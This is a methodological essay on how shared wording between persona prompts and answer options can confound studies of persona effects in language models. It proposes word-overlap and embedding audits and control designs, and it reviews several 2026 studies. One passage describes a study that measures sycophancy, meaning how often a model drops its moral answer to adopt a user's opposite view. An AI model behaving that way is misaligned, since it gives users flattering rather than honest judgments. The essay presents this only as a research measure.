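| "You enjoy a gamble" | "Accept the gamble" | Rise | Rise | Rise |
| "You are daring" | "Accept the gamble" | No change | Rise | Rise |
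| "You enjoy a gamble" | "Flip the coin" | No change | Rise | Rise |
| "You never gamble" | "Accept the gamble" | Rise | Rise | Fall |
| "Your neighbor enjoys a gamble" | "Accept the gamble" | Rise | Rise | No change |

Renaming the option does not rule out leakage. If the persona still raises acceptance when the option is "Flip the coin", repetition of the word "gamble" cannot explain the increase, but the association between gambling and coin flips could. Experiments that rewrite personas can separate both wording effects from a trait effect by denying the trait, as discussed earlier, or by assigning it to someone else.

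Two details of the task could weaken entrainment. First, the options already contain "gamble" and "payment", so both words appear in the prompt even without a persona. The persona adds another mention, while the experiments on random words compared one mention with none. Second, if the model writes out "Accept the gamble", the word "Accept" determines the choice before the model reaches "gamble". Entrainment would act more directly if the answer began with "gamble", or if researchers scored the probability of each option's full text.

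None of these researchers measured choices driven by a persona. They mostly studied words that should not affect the answer, whereas a persona is supposed to affect it. Their numbers can still give a sense of scale. If a risky association shifted the log-odds by 0.66, as the indirect gender concepts did, acceptance in the gamble example would rise from 40% to about 56%, accounting for 16 of the 30 percentage points. The shift in a real persona task could be much smaller or larger, particularly with a newer model, since all the models in these studies date from 2025 or earlier.

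### Answers in letters or numbers

Many persona experiments restrict the model's answer to a letter, a color or a number. If the options are "A: Accept the gamble" and "B: Keep the sure payment", and the model must reply with one letter, a tendency to repeat the word "gamble" from the prompt cannot directly raise the probability of "A". The same is true when the answer is a color, as in Phelps and Russell's prisoner's dilemma, or a number of cards, as in the task that Kocielnik and colleagues used.

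Words in a persona can still affect a letter answer indirectly, because the model has to connect each letter with the text beside it. A persona about gambling, for example, could make the text beside "A" more influential. Leakage could also affect a numerical answer, for example if the model associates "bold" with large amounts. A number in the persona, such as an age of 25, is a separate surface cue when the model can answer "25".

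## Measuring overlap between persona text and outcome text

A researcher can check for shared wording before running any trials, because the persona and the task are already written. This audit compares the persona with every piece of outcome text, first by words and then by meaning. It identifies each word that could change an answer and the option that word would favor.

### The audit step by step

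1. Collect the persona and all the outcome text, which includes the instructions, the options, the permitted answers and the scoring labels. Mark which parts the model sees.
2. Put everything in lower case, remove function words such as "you", "the" and "and", and cut the remaining words to their stems.
3. List the words that the persona shares with each option.
4. Calculate the Jaccard overlap, which measures shared vocabulary.
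5. Calculate the cosine similarity of sentence embeddings, which measures closeness in meaning.
6. Compare the scores across all the options, including those the persona should reject.

Scoring labels are easy to forget in the first step. Some, such as "cooperate" in Phelps and Russell's prisoner's dilemma, exist only in the researchers' code, so the model never sees them. Others appear in the prompt as answers the model can give, and a word they share with the persona could affect the reply.

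Stemming lets "gamble" and "gambling" count as one word, but the programs that do it are crude. The widely used Porter stemmer reduces both words to "gambl" but leaves "gambler" unchanged, so it misses the match between "You are a gambler" and "Accept the gamble". Reading the word lists catches such cases.

The Jaccard overlap of two sets of words is the number of words in both sets divided by the number in at least one:

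J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The score is 0 when the sets have no words in common and 1 when they are identical. "You are bold and you enjoy a gamble" becomes {bold, enjoy, gamble}, and "Accept the gamble" becomes {accept, gamble}. These sets share one of their four distinct words, so the score is 1/4. The other option, {keep, sure, payment}, shares no words with the persona and scores 0. The table adds three variants of the persona.

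| Persona | "Accept the gamble" | "Keep the sure payment" |
|---|---|---|
| "You are bold and you enjoy a gamble" | 1/4 | 0 |
| "You are bold and you never gamble" | 1/4 | 0 |
| "You are cautious and you prefer a sure payment" | 0 | 2/5 |
| "You are bold and you enjoy uncertainty" | 0 | 0 |

The difference between the two columns matters more than either score alone. For example, with the options "Accept the gamble" and "Refuse the gamble", the bold persona would score 1/4 on both, a difference of zero. The cautious persona in the third row overlaps more with its preferred option than the bold persona does with the gamble.

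Jaccard overlap also shrinks as the persona gets longer. If a biography has 40 different content words, including "gamble", its overlap with "Accept the gamble" is 1/41, or about 0.02, even though the shared word is still in the prompt. For long personas, the share of the option's content words that also appear in the persona is more useful. Here that share is 1/2 for both the biography and the single sentence.

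### Closeness in meaning

The last row of the table replaces "gamble" with "uncertainty". The persona is now {bold, enjoy, uncertainty}, which shares no words with {accept, gamble}, so the overlap falls from 1/4 to 0/5. The meaning changes much less, because a gamble is a choice with an uncertain result and someone who enjoys uncertainty has an obvious reason to accept one. Real personas use such wording too. The risk-seeking persona in the materials of Kocielnik and colleagues describes someone "drawn to uncertainty and large uncertain gains" and never mentions gambling.

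Sentence embeddings can pick up this kind of similarity. An embedding program turns a text into a list of numbers, called a vector, and developers train it so that texts with related meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The usual comparison is the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

The cosine of two vectors is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths. The dot product multiplies the two vectors' numbers at each position and adds the results. The cosine is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions.

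Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, and few have a meaning a person could name, so this invented example uses only two. Suppose the first number measures how much a text concerns money and chance, and the second is positive if the text favors risk and negative if it opposes it. The "uncertainty" persona is (3, 1), "Accept the gamble" is (4, 1), and "Keep the sure payment" is (4, −1). The persona's cosine with the gamble is 13/13.04, or 0.997. Its cosine with the sure payment is 11/13.04, or 0.84.

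Both scores are high because all three texts concern the same subject, and the disagreement about risk takes up only a small part of each vector. Opposites often score as similar because embedding programs learn largely from the contexts in which words appear, and "accept" and "refuse" appear in many of the same contexts. A cosine of 0.84 could mean that the persona supports an option, opposes it, or only deals with the same topic.

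Word counts can also score opposite instructions as similar. Kocielnik and colleagues wrote the opposite instructions "Maximize risk" and "Minimize risk". Their Jaccard overlap is 1/3, which is higher than the overlap between the bold persona and the gamble it is supposed to prefer. The persona that never gambles also gets the same scores as the one that enjoys gambling. Many programs discard "not" along with other function words, so "You are a gambler" and "You are not a gambler" produce identical word lists.

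Cosine scores also need reference points, since different embedding programs can give the same pair of texts quite different scores. A researcher can find the top of the range by scoring text taken from the options, and the bottom by scoring a persona unrelated to the task. For a gambling task, the unrelated persona could be a makeup artist who reviews products, one of the neutral roles in the experiments by Kocielnik and colleagues.

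### An audit of two questionnaires

Kocielnik and colleagues applied both measures to their own materials. They had used contrasting descriptions of people to build steering vectors, which are directions added to a model's internal activations to shift its answers without changing the prompt. Some of these vectors changed the model's self-reports on the two questionnaires, the BFI-44 and DOSPERT. The researchers wanted to know whether the descriptions had this effect because they conveyed a disposition or because they resembled the questionnaire items.

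They compared every description with every scored item and calculated the average and highest scores. The average can hide a close match. Six of their clauses describe a risk-taker, one for each type of risk in DOSPERT, and the questionnaire has 30 items, which makes 180 pairs. Most of these pairs are barely related, such as a clause about skydiving and an item about tax deductions. If one pair scored 0.300 and the others scored 0, the average would be less than 0.002. The highest score would reveal the match, but it tends to rise with the number of pairs because each new pair is another chance for a coincidental match.

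The researchers also needed to know how high a score could realistically go. For each questionnaire they included a control text built from the scored items themselves, which sets a ceiling. These are the highest scores:

| Text | Questionnaire | Word overlap (Jaccard) | Semantic overlap (cosine) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control built from the items | DOSPERT | 0.667 | 0.859 |
| Risk clauses | DOSPERT | 0.300 | 0.722 |
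| Control built from the items | BFI-44 | 0.400 | 0.718 |
| Big Five profile | BFI-44 | 0.400 | 0.717 |

Even the controls score well below 1 on word overlap, probably because they contain extra words. For example, the BFI control reads "I see myself as someone who is talkative", while the item is only "is talkative". An overlap of 0.400 is as high as the score for text copied from the questionnaire, even though it is below the middle of the 0-to-1 scale.

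One persona clause and one DOSPERT item have an overlap of 0.300, the figure reported for the risk clauses. The clause describes a person who "invests a big share of income in a speculative, high-volatility stock". The item is "Investing 5% of your annual income in a very speculative stock". Without stemming, they share "income", "speculative" and "stock" out of ten different content words across both texts. With stemming, "invests" and "investing" also match, and the overlap rises to 4/9, or 0.444. Two audits are therefore comparable only if they process words the same way.

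The risk clauses reach less than half of the ceiling for shared words but about 84% of the ceiling for meaning, as one would expect from clauses that paraphrase a questionnaire's subjects. "Happily bets a large sum on a single hand of cards" has no exact word in common with "Betting a day's income at the horse races" except "a", yet both describe someone who gambles with a lot of money. The 84% may exaggerate the similarity, because unrelated sentences can have a cosine well above 0.

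The risk clauses closely match the DOSPERT items in wording, but the researchers found a further reason not to treat them as copies. They built one steering vector from the risk clauses and another from agreement with the items. The two vectors were almost unrelated, with a cosine of at most 0.036 in any of the four models. By comparison, two vectors built from descriptions of people had cosines of 0.58 to 0.77.

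The Big Five profile is harder to defend. It consists of 15 phrases such as "extremely outgoing, energetic, sociable, and assertive", none of which mentions risk. That phrase alone shares two of five content words with the BFI item "is outgoing, sociable", for a score of 0.400. Kocielnik and colleagues acknowledge that content overlap is a serious objection here. When a model steered with this profile rates itself as more outgoing, it may be responding to words the profile shares with the item.

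Shared adjectives are a weaker explanation for the profile's effect on DOSPERT, because DOSPERT items describe activities and do not use the profile's adjectives. Shared adjectives alone would also not explain why steering vectors from Big Five descriptions moved DOSPERT scores about as far as BFI scores in the main experiments.

### Shared sentence form

Two texts can also be similar in form. The risk clauses follow the opening "Act as if you're someone who", and each BFI item follows "I see myself as someone who". DOSPERT items have no such opening and name an activity, such as "Bungee jumping off a tall bridge".

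This difference could explain why the steering vector built from the risk clauses moved the BFI more than it moved DOSPERT, even though Kocielnik and colleagues derived those clauses from DOSPERT's categories. The reverse would be expected from content overlap, since the clauses' highest word overlap was 0.189 greater with DOSPERT than with the BFI. The researchers suggest that the shared sentence form helps the vector affect the BFI, and warn that a low content score does not rule out a confound.

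Another of their checks makes the explanation less certain. When they removed the opening from the descriptions, the effects on the two questionnaires changed together. If the opening had favored the BFI, removing it should have reduced the BFI effect more than the DOSPERT effect. Sentence form is therefore a plausible but unproven influence on these results.

A standard audit would miss the influence of sentence form, because it discards most of the words that make up that form. One remedy is to replace the content of each text with a blank and compare what remains, such as "Act as if you're someone who ___" and "I see myself as someone who ___". The comparison should also include the answer format, because a persona that describes someone who "rates everything a five out of five" overlaps in form with any questionnaire that uses a five-point scale, whatever the items are about.

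### Personas that repeat a questionnaire

When a model writes the persona, the persona text can overlap with the outcome text without the researcher's knowledge. In *The Personality Trap*, Amidei, Ferreira and colleagues (2026) gave five models completed copies of the EPQR-A, a personality questionnaire with 24 yes-or-no questions, and asked them to write a biography of each respondent. The 826 sets of answers came from an earlier simulation with GPT-4o. In the prompt, the researchers told the models not to include or refer to the original questions.

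The wording of the biographies still resembled the questions. In one, the subject "rarely stays in the background during social occasions", which closely follows the question "Do you tend to keep in the background on social occasions?" In another, people are "always practicing what they preach", and the last question on the list is "Do you always practice what you preach?"

The first echo also repeats words from the question while implying a "no", because the biography says Alex rarely stays in the background. The full sentence begins by saying that Alex enjoys connecting with people. Leaving out the name, it and the question share three of their ten distinct content words, a Jaccard overlap of 0.30. That equals the highest score for the risk clauses in the DOSPERT audit.

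The researchers then had the models answer the same questionnaire in character. On the extraversion questions, the answers matched the originals 88% to 98% of the time, depending on the model. This is weak evidence of an induced personality, because a model can simply copy the answer if the biography contains it alongside a lightly edited version of the question.

Amidei and colleagues recognized the problem and tested the personas on a second questionnaire, the BFI. Extraversion scores on the two questionnaires correlated at 0.94 to 0.99, and neuroticism scores at 0.70 to 0.93. (A correlation of 1 means two scores rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means they have no linear relationship.) The researchers took this as a sign that the models had captured the traits at a deeper level.

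The second questionnaire shares vocabulary with the first. The EPQR-A includes the question "Are you a talkative person?" and the BFI has the item "is talkative". Both also use "quiet", "nervous" and forms of "worry" and "mood". A biography that repeats the first questionnaire will therefore contain words from the second.

The results for a third trait fit this concern. The EPQR-A also measures psychoticism, a trait associated with aggression and disregard for rules, through questions about debt, drugs, marriage and society's rules. The researchers expected people with high psychoticism to score low on agreeableness in the BFI, whose items concern helpfulness, quarrels and forgiveness. The two scales share almost no distinctive words, and instead of the expected negative correlation, the researchers found a correlation close to zero in four models and 0.44 in the fifth. The psychoticism scale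 is also known to be less reliable than the others, which the researchers consider a possible explanation.

Shared words can't fully explain these results. Psychoticism correlated with openness at 0.50 to 0.71, even though the two scales share very little vocabulary. The models must have carried something other than wording from the first questionnaire to the second, perhaps through the details they added. For example, GPT-4o described many of the personas with maximum psychoticism as writers and artists, and several of the BFI's openness items are about art.

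For generated personas, the audit should use the finished biography rather than the instruction that produced it. It should also include the source questionnaire, even if the final experiment uses a different one.

### The slot-machine study

A gambling experiment is a harder case because its personas share the same word with every relevant label. In *Persona-Conditioned Risk Behavior in Large Language Models*, Dubedy (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 play a simulated slot machine as a rich, middle-income or poor person. In each round, the model could choose how much to bet or stop for good. A win paid double the stake. The chance of winning was 50% on one machine and 35% on another. On a third, it started at 40% and rose after each loss, up to 80%. The model did not know how the machines worked.

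Each persona had its own starting balance and goal, and played 50 sessions of up to 50 rounds on each machine. In each round, the model's reply included a decision (PLAY or STOP), a bet, several ratings and a strategy label. The permitted labels were RISK_SEEKING, RISK_AVERSE, RISK_NEUTRAL and EXPLORATION.

| Persona | Starting balance | Goal | Overlap with RISK_SEEKING | Overlap with RISK_AVERSE | Average rounds |
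|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rich | $10,000 | "Preserve wealth and avoid unnecessary risk." | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1.1 |
| Middle | $500 | "Achieve steady growth while managing risk." | 1/6 | 1/6 | 7.8 |
| Poor | $50 | "Take calculated risks to improve your financial situation." | 1/7 | 1/7 | 37.4 |

After stemming, all three goals and both labels contain "risk", so each goal overlaps equally with both labels. None of the goals shares a word with PLAY or STOP. The repetition of "risk" therefore cannot explain why one persona kept playing and another stopped.

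The verbs link each persona's goal to a different choice. Taking risks means seeking them, so the poor persona's goal is nearly a paraphrase of RISK_SEEKING. Being averse to risk means avoiding it, so the rich persona's goal is nearly a paraphrase of RISK_AVERSE. The model chose RISK_SEEKING in about 85% of the poor persona's rounds and RISK_AVERSE in almost all of the rich persona's. Instruction-following is enough to produce this result, but a count of shared words doesn't show that.

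The goals also largely determine the decision to play. The rich persona's median bet was $0, so in a typical session the model declined to play at the first opportunity. Someone told to preserve wealth and avoid unnecessary risk has little reason to start playing a slot machine, which is an unnecessary risk.

The poor persona's goal calls for taking risks but does not specify how many. Its median session reached the 50-round limit, so the average of 37.4 may understate how long the model would have played without the limit. The analysis of bet sizes covers 5,604 of this persona's 5,609 rounds, which suggests that the model almost never chose to stop and that many of the shorter sessions ended when the money ran out. If so, the difference between the averages mostly reflects how rarely the model stopped under this persona and how rarely it played at all under the other.

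Dubedy anticipates the objection that the prompts produced these results. It replies that the poor persona's goal does not specify a RISK_SEEKING label in 85% of rounds, a CURIOUS emotional label in 80%, or sessions 34 times as long as the rich persona's. These examples differ in how well they answer the objection.

The strategy label is the weakest of them, because it restates the goal. Session length is somewhat better, but a model that applied "take risks" afresh in every round would also play until it reached the limit or ran out of money. The word "calculated" should have led the model to stop sooner on the machine with a 35% chance of winning, where each dollar bet returned 70 cents on average. Yet the persona's risk ratings barely changed over a session (correlation with round number: 0.03), so there is little sign that the model was calculating as it played.

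The emotional label is the best example of behavior that is not stated in the goal. The goal contains nothing about curiosity, and the permitted emotions included ANALYTICAL, which is closer in meaning to "calculated". But the label is weak evidence about what caused the gambling, because Dubedy concludes that the model probably chose its emotional labels to suit decisions it had already made. On the 35% machine, for instance, the poor persona combined CAUTIOUS with RISK_SEEKING 302 times.

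The broader claim is that GPT-4.1 reproduced prospect theory without instruction. According to this theory, people tend to avoid risk when they expect gains and accept it when they face losses. But the experiment did instruct one persona to take risks and another to avoid them, in line with the theory's predictions. Dubedy also considers the simpler explanation that the model reproduced stereotypes of rich and poor people, and says the data cannot easily separate the two. The model may also have followed the goals it was given, which would explain its choices without the theory or the stereotypes.

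Wealth and goal also changed together. The persona with $50 always had the goal of taking risks, and the one with $10,000 always had the goal of avoiding them. Dubedy lists the 200-fold difference in balances as a limitation and proposes testing amounts in between. That would not separate the effect of wealth from the effect of the goal if each new balance came with its own goal. The experiment used only three of the nine possible combinations of three balances and three goals. If a persona with $50 and the rich persona's goal also stopped after one round, the goal would be the more likely cause.

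Bet size may overlap less with the persona text, because the answer is a number and no goal mentions an amount. The poor persona bet fewer dollars per round on average than the middle-income persona ($6.74 versus $22.48) but a larger share of its starting balance (13.5% versus 4.5%). However, the balance itself could produce this pattern, because a player with $50 cannot bet much more than a few dollars at a time and still keep playing.

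### Overlap and cause

A high overlap score means that shared words might cause a persona's effect, but they may have no influence. Kocielnik and colleagues tested the effect of task vocabulary using pairs of sentences such as "I turned over 12 cards from the deck" and "I opened 12 boxes from the crate". A steering vector built from this contrast affected neither the tasks nor the questionnaires more than random directions did, even though one sentence in each pair used the card game's vocabulary.

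Low scores can be equally misleading. The self-interested persona that Horton and colleagues used would score 0 with both options, yet the models followed it almost perfectly.

Scores are most useful for deciding which words to test. In the gamble example, the audit flags "gamble" because it appears in the persona and in only one of the options. The next step is to replace that word, leave the rest of the persona unchanged, and measure acceptance again.

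## Rewriting personas without trait adjectives

Deleting a flagged word from a persona also changes the persona's meaning and length. If the model then chooses differently, researchers cannot tell from that edit alone which of these changes was responsible. They can separate the changes by writing several versions of the persona, each removing or keeping something different.

Suppose the persona is "You are a bold, risk-taking chef who left a hotel job to open a restaurant." The model again chooses between the $100 gamble and the sure $50, but the risky option now reads "Take the risk". After stemming, "risk-taking" contains both of that option's content words, "take" and "risk", and "bold" is close to the option in meaning.

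| Control | Text before the task |
|---|---|
| Adjectives deleted | "You are a chef who left a hotel job to open a restaurant." |
| Adjectives paraphrased | "You are a chef who is at ease when nobody knows how things will turn out. You left a hotel job to open a restaurant." |
| Life history | "You are a chef. You crossed a desert alone at 19, and at 30 you left a hotel job and put your savings into a restaurant." |
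| Words without a persona | "Two answers in today's crossword are 'bold' and 'risk-taking'." |
| Trait negated | "You are not bold or risk-taking. You are a chef who left a hotel job to open a restaurant." |
| Options renamed | The original persona, with the options called "Plan K" and "Plan M" |

### What each control isolates

Deleting the adjectives shows how much of the effect the rest of the persona can produce, but only if the rest still describes a character. Deleting them from Han and colleagues' persona "You are a character who is agreeable, supportive, compassionate" would leave only "You are a character who is".

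Paraphrasing the persona prompt keeps the trait but removes the words the prompt shares with the measured choice. If the model still accepts the gamble just as often, the repeated words were not necessary for the result. But the paraphrase is still about uncertainty, so semantic leakage and instruction-following remain possible explanations.

A life history leaves the model to infer the trait from events. These events have to come from a different area of life than the task. If the prompt says a chef "once bet a month's wages on a horse", it describes conduct that the model could simply repeat in the gamble. A life history also adds details, such as an age or a desert, that may affect the answer independently of the trait.

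The crossword sentence contains the adjectives but doesn't apply them to anyone. Any rise in acceptance is therefore a fairly direct measure of keyword priming, though it could be an underestimate, because a model may give little weight to a remark about a crossword. "Your neighbor is bold and risk-taking" is a useful second version because it applies the adjectives to a person, but someone other than the model.

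A negated persona, such as the earlier one that never gambles, repeats the option's words while denying the trait. If acceptance falls, the meaning had more influence than the words, but priming could still have kept acceptance from falling further. To estimate the effect of priming, a researcher can add a denial that shares no words with the option, such as "You like to know how things will turn out." If acceptance is 20% with the negated wording and 15% with this sentence, the shared words may account for the 5-point difference, provided both versions deny the trait equally strongly.

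Renaming the options removes the overlap from the task without changing the persona's description of the trait. The description of the payoffs must also avoid "risk" and "take". A model can favor any label regardless of the option it names, so the program should swap "Plan K" and "Plan M" at random, as Phelps and Russell did with their colors.

### Calculating retention

Retention is the fraction of an effect that remains after a researcher removes a suspected surface cue. The calculation needs acceptance rates with no persona, with the original persona and with the edited one. These invented results also include the crossword sentence:

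| Text before the task | Acceptance | Log-odds | Rise in points | Rise in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No persona | 50% | 0 | | |
| Original persona | 90% | 2.20 | 40 | 2.20 |
| Adjectives deleted | 65% | 0.62 | 15 | 0.62 |
| Words without a persona | 55% | 0.20 | 5 | 0.20 |

In percentage points, retention is:

(65 − 50) / (90 − 50) = 15/40 = 37.5%

In log-odds, it is 0.62/2.20, or about 28%. The figures differ because log-odds give more weight to percentage points near 100%. Both scales are valid, but a researcher who chooses one after seeing the results can make the adjectives look more or less important.

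Retention also becomes unreliable when the original effect is small. Suppose the original persona raises acceptance from 50% to only 54%, and the edited one raises it to 52%. Retention is then 50%. But with 100 replies per version, each acceptance rate has a standard error of about 5 points, so both rises could be due to chance.

### Why the remainder is not a priming share

Without the adjectives, 37.5% of the effect remains. The words alone produce only 12.5% of the effect (5 of 40 points), or about 9% in log-odds. The remaining half, 20 points, appears only when the adjectives describe the chef, so keyword priming does not account for all of the 62.5% lost when the adjectives are removed.

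Deleting trait adjectives can also remove information about the persona. A chef who left a hotel to open a restaurant might love risk, or might have planned the move for years with a rich partner. The words "bold" and "risk-taking" indicate the first. Without them, even a model that responded only to meaning, not to repeated words, would accept the gamble less often.

The words and the persona can also interact. The word "risk-taking" may affect the answer more in a sentence that begins "You are" than in a remark about a crossword. The extra effect would then depend on both the word and the persona, with no natural way to divide it between them.

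The share of the effect assigned to the adjectives therefore depends on what else is in the prompt. Adding them raises acceptance by 5 points when the prompt contains nothing else and by 25 points when it already contains the rest of the persona. These increases are 12.5% and 62.5% of the effect in points, or 9% and 72% in log-odds. More replies would make these estimates more precise but wouldn't show which one measures priming.

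### Crossing trait content with word overlap

A two-by-two design varies the trait content and the shared words separately. The four invented results seem to fit one:

| | No shared words | Shared words |
|---|---|---|
| No trait content | 50% | 55% |
| Trait content | 65% | 90% |

If the two influences were additive, the last cell would be 70% (50 + 15 + 5), or 69% if added in log-odds. It is actually 90%, an interaction of about 20 points.

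The two personas in the bottom row differ in content as well as wording, so this is not yet a proper two-by-two design. The persona without adjectives contains less information about the chef's attitude to risk, so the paraphrased persona should replace it. If the paraphrased persona produced 85% acceptance, the shared words would add 5 points in each row and the interaction in points would disappear. Most of the 25 points lost by deleting the adjectives would then be due to lost meaning.

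The paraphrase has to describe the trait as strongly as the original does. To check this, researchers can show both personas to people who have not seen the task and ask how willing each chef would be to take a risk. They should also use several paraphrases, because any single phrase may have its own associations. Alternatively, they can leave the prompt unchanged and remove the cue from the model's internal activations.

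### Experiments that removed descriptive content

No one appears to have published an experiment that removes only the trait adjectives from a persona and then measures the model's choices. Researchers have removed related material, but in experiments on slightly different questions.

*Persona Following Is Not Selective Control* (2026) reports an experiment with an invented trait. Its definition used examples about variation in outcomes, investment choices and uncertain leisure activities. On 18 questions about the trait, the researchers measured an average shift of 15.48 in log-odds across five models, relative to a prompt with no information. Two replacements weakened it:

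- When a statement limiting the trait to risk replaced the examples, the shift was 9.38, a retention of 61%.
- With an arbitrary code as the control, it was 1.64, or 11%.

A shift of 1.64 is much smaller than one of 15.48, but it would still raise acceptance from 50% to about 84%. An arbitrary code has neither the vocabulary nor the meaning of the definition, so we can't separate their effects from the fall from 15.48 to 1.64. Deletion has the same problem on a smaller scale.

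The version limited to risk also shifted answers by 1.32 on 94 questions about other subjects. Repeated vocabulary is unlikely to cause shifts on those questions, because the researchers had checked the original examples against them and found that only two questions shared any word with the examples, in both cases a function word. But a persona that changes answers about unrelated subjects does not isolate risk either, and the model may be filling in the rest of a character.

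The masking experiments in *LEX-EC* (2026) removed words from texts that people had written rather than from persona prompts. The models then classified the writer's personality instead of making a choice. For students' introductory posts, the models' extraversion judgments had a detectable association with the writers' scores in seven of ten combinations of model and prompt before masking, and in two after it. For GPT-4o-mini with one of the prompts, the correlation fell from 0.226 to 0.062.

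A different analysis, which applied GPT-5.4-mini to a full corpus, found detectable associations for all five traits both before and after masking. So the masked words carried much of the usable information about extraversion in the student posts, but other features of the text were sometimes enough to detect a trait. Masking removed about 40% of the words in a set of Facebook posts and a similar proportion in the student posts, which took out a good deal of meaning as well as vocabulary.

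The life-history control has some indirect support. *Stories of Your Life as Others* (2026) turned real people's personality scores into persona prompts, had models give life-story interviews in character, and then estimated the original scores from the interviews alone. The estimates correlated with the real scores at 0.75, which is 85% of the ceiling set by how consistently people answer the same questionnaire twice. This shows that a life story can carry trait information, but not whether the stories avoided trait adjectives or whether a model that read one as its persona would make different choices.

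### Personas built from adjectives

Han and colleagues kept trait adjectives in every persona but varied which ones they used. They tested an agreeableness persona and a self-regulation persona ("disciplined, persistent, goal-oriented") on 12 chat-tuned models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They wrote each persona in three prompt formats with three sets of adjectives.

For the agreeableness persona, the behavioral measure was sycophancy, the tendency to adopt another person's opinion. The model answered "yes" or "no" to a moral dilemma, then saw the dilemma again with a user's opposite answer. The researchers counted how often it switched. For the self-regulation persona, they used the Columbia Card Task, a test of risk-taking, because people with strong self-control tend to take fewer risks.

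The analysis ran backwards from the usual direction. Han and colleagues used a model's scores to predict whether its prompt had contained the persona. Each coefficient is the change in the log-odds of a persona for an increase of one standard deviation in the score:

| Persona | Self-report of the same trait | Behavior |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | 3.6 to 4.4 | Sycophancy: −0.05 to 0.32 |
| Self-regulation | 2.2 to 2.9 | Cards turned: −0.14 to 0.20 |

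A rise of one standard deviation in self-reported agreeableness multiplied the odds that the persona was present by at least 37, while the same rise in sycophancy multiplied them by at most 1.4. Sycophancy significantly predicted the persona's presence in some prompt formats but not others, and card choices did not significantly predict it in any format.

Shared words could explain this pattern. Two of the three sets of agreeableness adjectives include "cooperative", and the BFI has the item "likes to cooperate with others". The moral dilemma task requires a "yes" or "no" answer and contains none of the persona's adjectives.

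But the design of the tasks could also explain these results. An agreeable person can be kind without giving up a moral judgment, so the sycophancy task may be a poor test of the trait. The card prompt tells the model to maximize its total points, so disciplined and undisciplined characters have the same goal. Comparing items within the questionnaire would be more informative. If shared words drive the self-reports, the persona should change the score for "likes to cooperate with others" more than the score for "has a forgiving nature", which repeats none of the persona's adjectives.

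The Big Five gamble experiment also kept its adjectives, but word overlap explains its results less well. *How Personality Traits Shape LLM Risk-Taking Behaviour* estimates how GPT-4o values money from the sure sums it would accept in place of 56 gambles. The formula gives a gain of x dollars the subjective value x^α. If the model does not also distort the probabilities, a 50% chance of $100 is worth $50 to it when α is 1 and about $45 when α is 0.88. A higher α means the model is more willing to gamble for gains.

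They changed one trait at a time, from low to high, and correlated its level with α:

| Trait | Some adjectives at the high end | Correlation with α |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | imaginative, curious, spontaneous | 0.63 |
| Extraversion | bold, adventurous and daring, talkative | 0.28 |
| Agreeableness | trustful, generous, cooperative | 0.04 |
| Neuroticism | anxious, tense, impulsive | 0.01 |
| Conscientiousness | thrifty, orderly, thorough | −0.25 |

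Only the correlations for openness and extraversion were statistically significant. Openness had the strongest correlation, as it does in research on people. If the answers depended on how close the trait words were to the vocabulary of risk, extraversion should have had the strongest, because its list contains "bold" and "adventurous and daring". Semantic overlap may still play a part, since the openness scale runs from "predictable" to "spontaneous", and a sure payment is the predictable choice. A correlation shows how consistently α follows the trait level, but not how much α changes.

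Even with the strongest wording, the researchers could not get GPT-4o to be risk-seeking for gains, that is, to value a gamble above its average payout. A model that simply treated "extremely bold" as an instruction to gamble should have gone further.

The older GPT-4-Turbo's result looks much more like a response to particular words. The low levels of openness all use one list of adjectives ("uncreative", "predictable") with different qualifiers, and the high levels use the opposite list. Risk-taking rose with openness within the low levels and largely did so within the high levels. Over the whole range, however, the relationship was negative, which a scale that tested only one list would have missed. GPT-4-Turbo seems to have responded to the qualifiers as expected but not to the change from one list to its opposite. The researchers suggest that it learned separate links between risk and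 each group of adjectives.

### Rewording at constant meaning

Two studies from 2026 reworded the prompt while trying to keep its meaning the same. Neither removed trait words as such.

Schwager, Hau and colleagues (2026), in *The Unsampled Truth*, gave 13 small open models two personality questionnaires. They used five personas and worded each one five ways. They also wrote five versions of the task instruction and of each questionnaire item, and used five sets of answer symbols, such as 1–5 and A–E. All combinations together give 625 prompts for each persona and item.

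The Wasserstein distance between two prompts is how far the probabilities a model gives to the five answers would have to move along the scale to turn one prompt's set into the other's. If all the probability moves from "agree" to "strongly agree", the distance is 1, and if half of it moves, the distance is 0.5. By this measure, two prompts that were supposed to mean the same thing gave BFI answers 0.5 to 1.05 steps apart on average, depending on the model.

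In most models, rewording the persona or the item changed the answers less than changing the instruction or the answer symbols did. Replacing numbers with letters as option labels, for example, can change the answers more than rewriting the whole persona. For many items, these four kinds of changes together explained more of the variation in answers than the choice of persona did.

The small effect of persona wording is only partly reassuring. Schwager and colleagues note that a model may be insensitive to part of a prompt because it failed to process that part. Their paraphrases also weren't designed to add questionnaire words to the personas or remove them, so the experiment doesn't test lexical overlap. It also measured self-reports rather than choices.

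Their materials also show how hard it is to keep a persona's meaning constant. One persona, Antonia Crockett, is a 28-year-old who likes photography and yoga and sometimes puts off reviewing her finances. In one rewording, she has "financial struggles" and feels "the heavy weight of economic pressure". That version also omits her name, age and both hobbies. In a gambling task, changing the persona from careless to poor could easily alter the choice, and a researcher might mistake that for an effect of vocabulary.

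The other study, *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026), comes closer to measuring choices. It turned 57 attributes into statements such as "You accept moderate risk." Models with 7 to 9 billion parameters then chose between two options, A and B, on matters of opinion, everyday decisions and social judgments. The study defined a persona effect as the change in the log-odds of choosing A when one attribute changed.

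They mainly wanted to know whether effects measured in one setting can predict effects in another. For each attribute, they calculated a gain, the factor by which a model's later training had multiplied the attribute's effect. They then changed the prompt. One new version described the persona in the third person and replaced "Situation" with "Scenario", but kept the content of the trait statement.

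After such rewording, the old gains predicted answers to new questions less well than newly fitted gains did in all six pairs of models tested, even when the researchers multiplied the old gains by one overall factor. One factor may not be enough. In an invented example where the gains for risk tolerance and religious belief are 3 and 2 under one wording but 2 and 3 under another, no single multiplier turns the first pair into the second.

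The old and new gains had a similarity of 0.97 to 0.99, mostly because they shared a high average. With the average removed, their correlation was only 0.15 to 0.63, so a simple comparison would have hidden the problem. When Zhou and colleagues changed only the worked examples in the prompt, the old gains remained useful in four of the six pairs.

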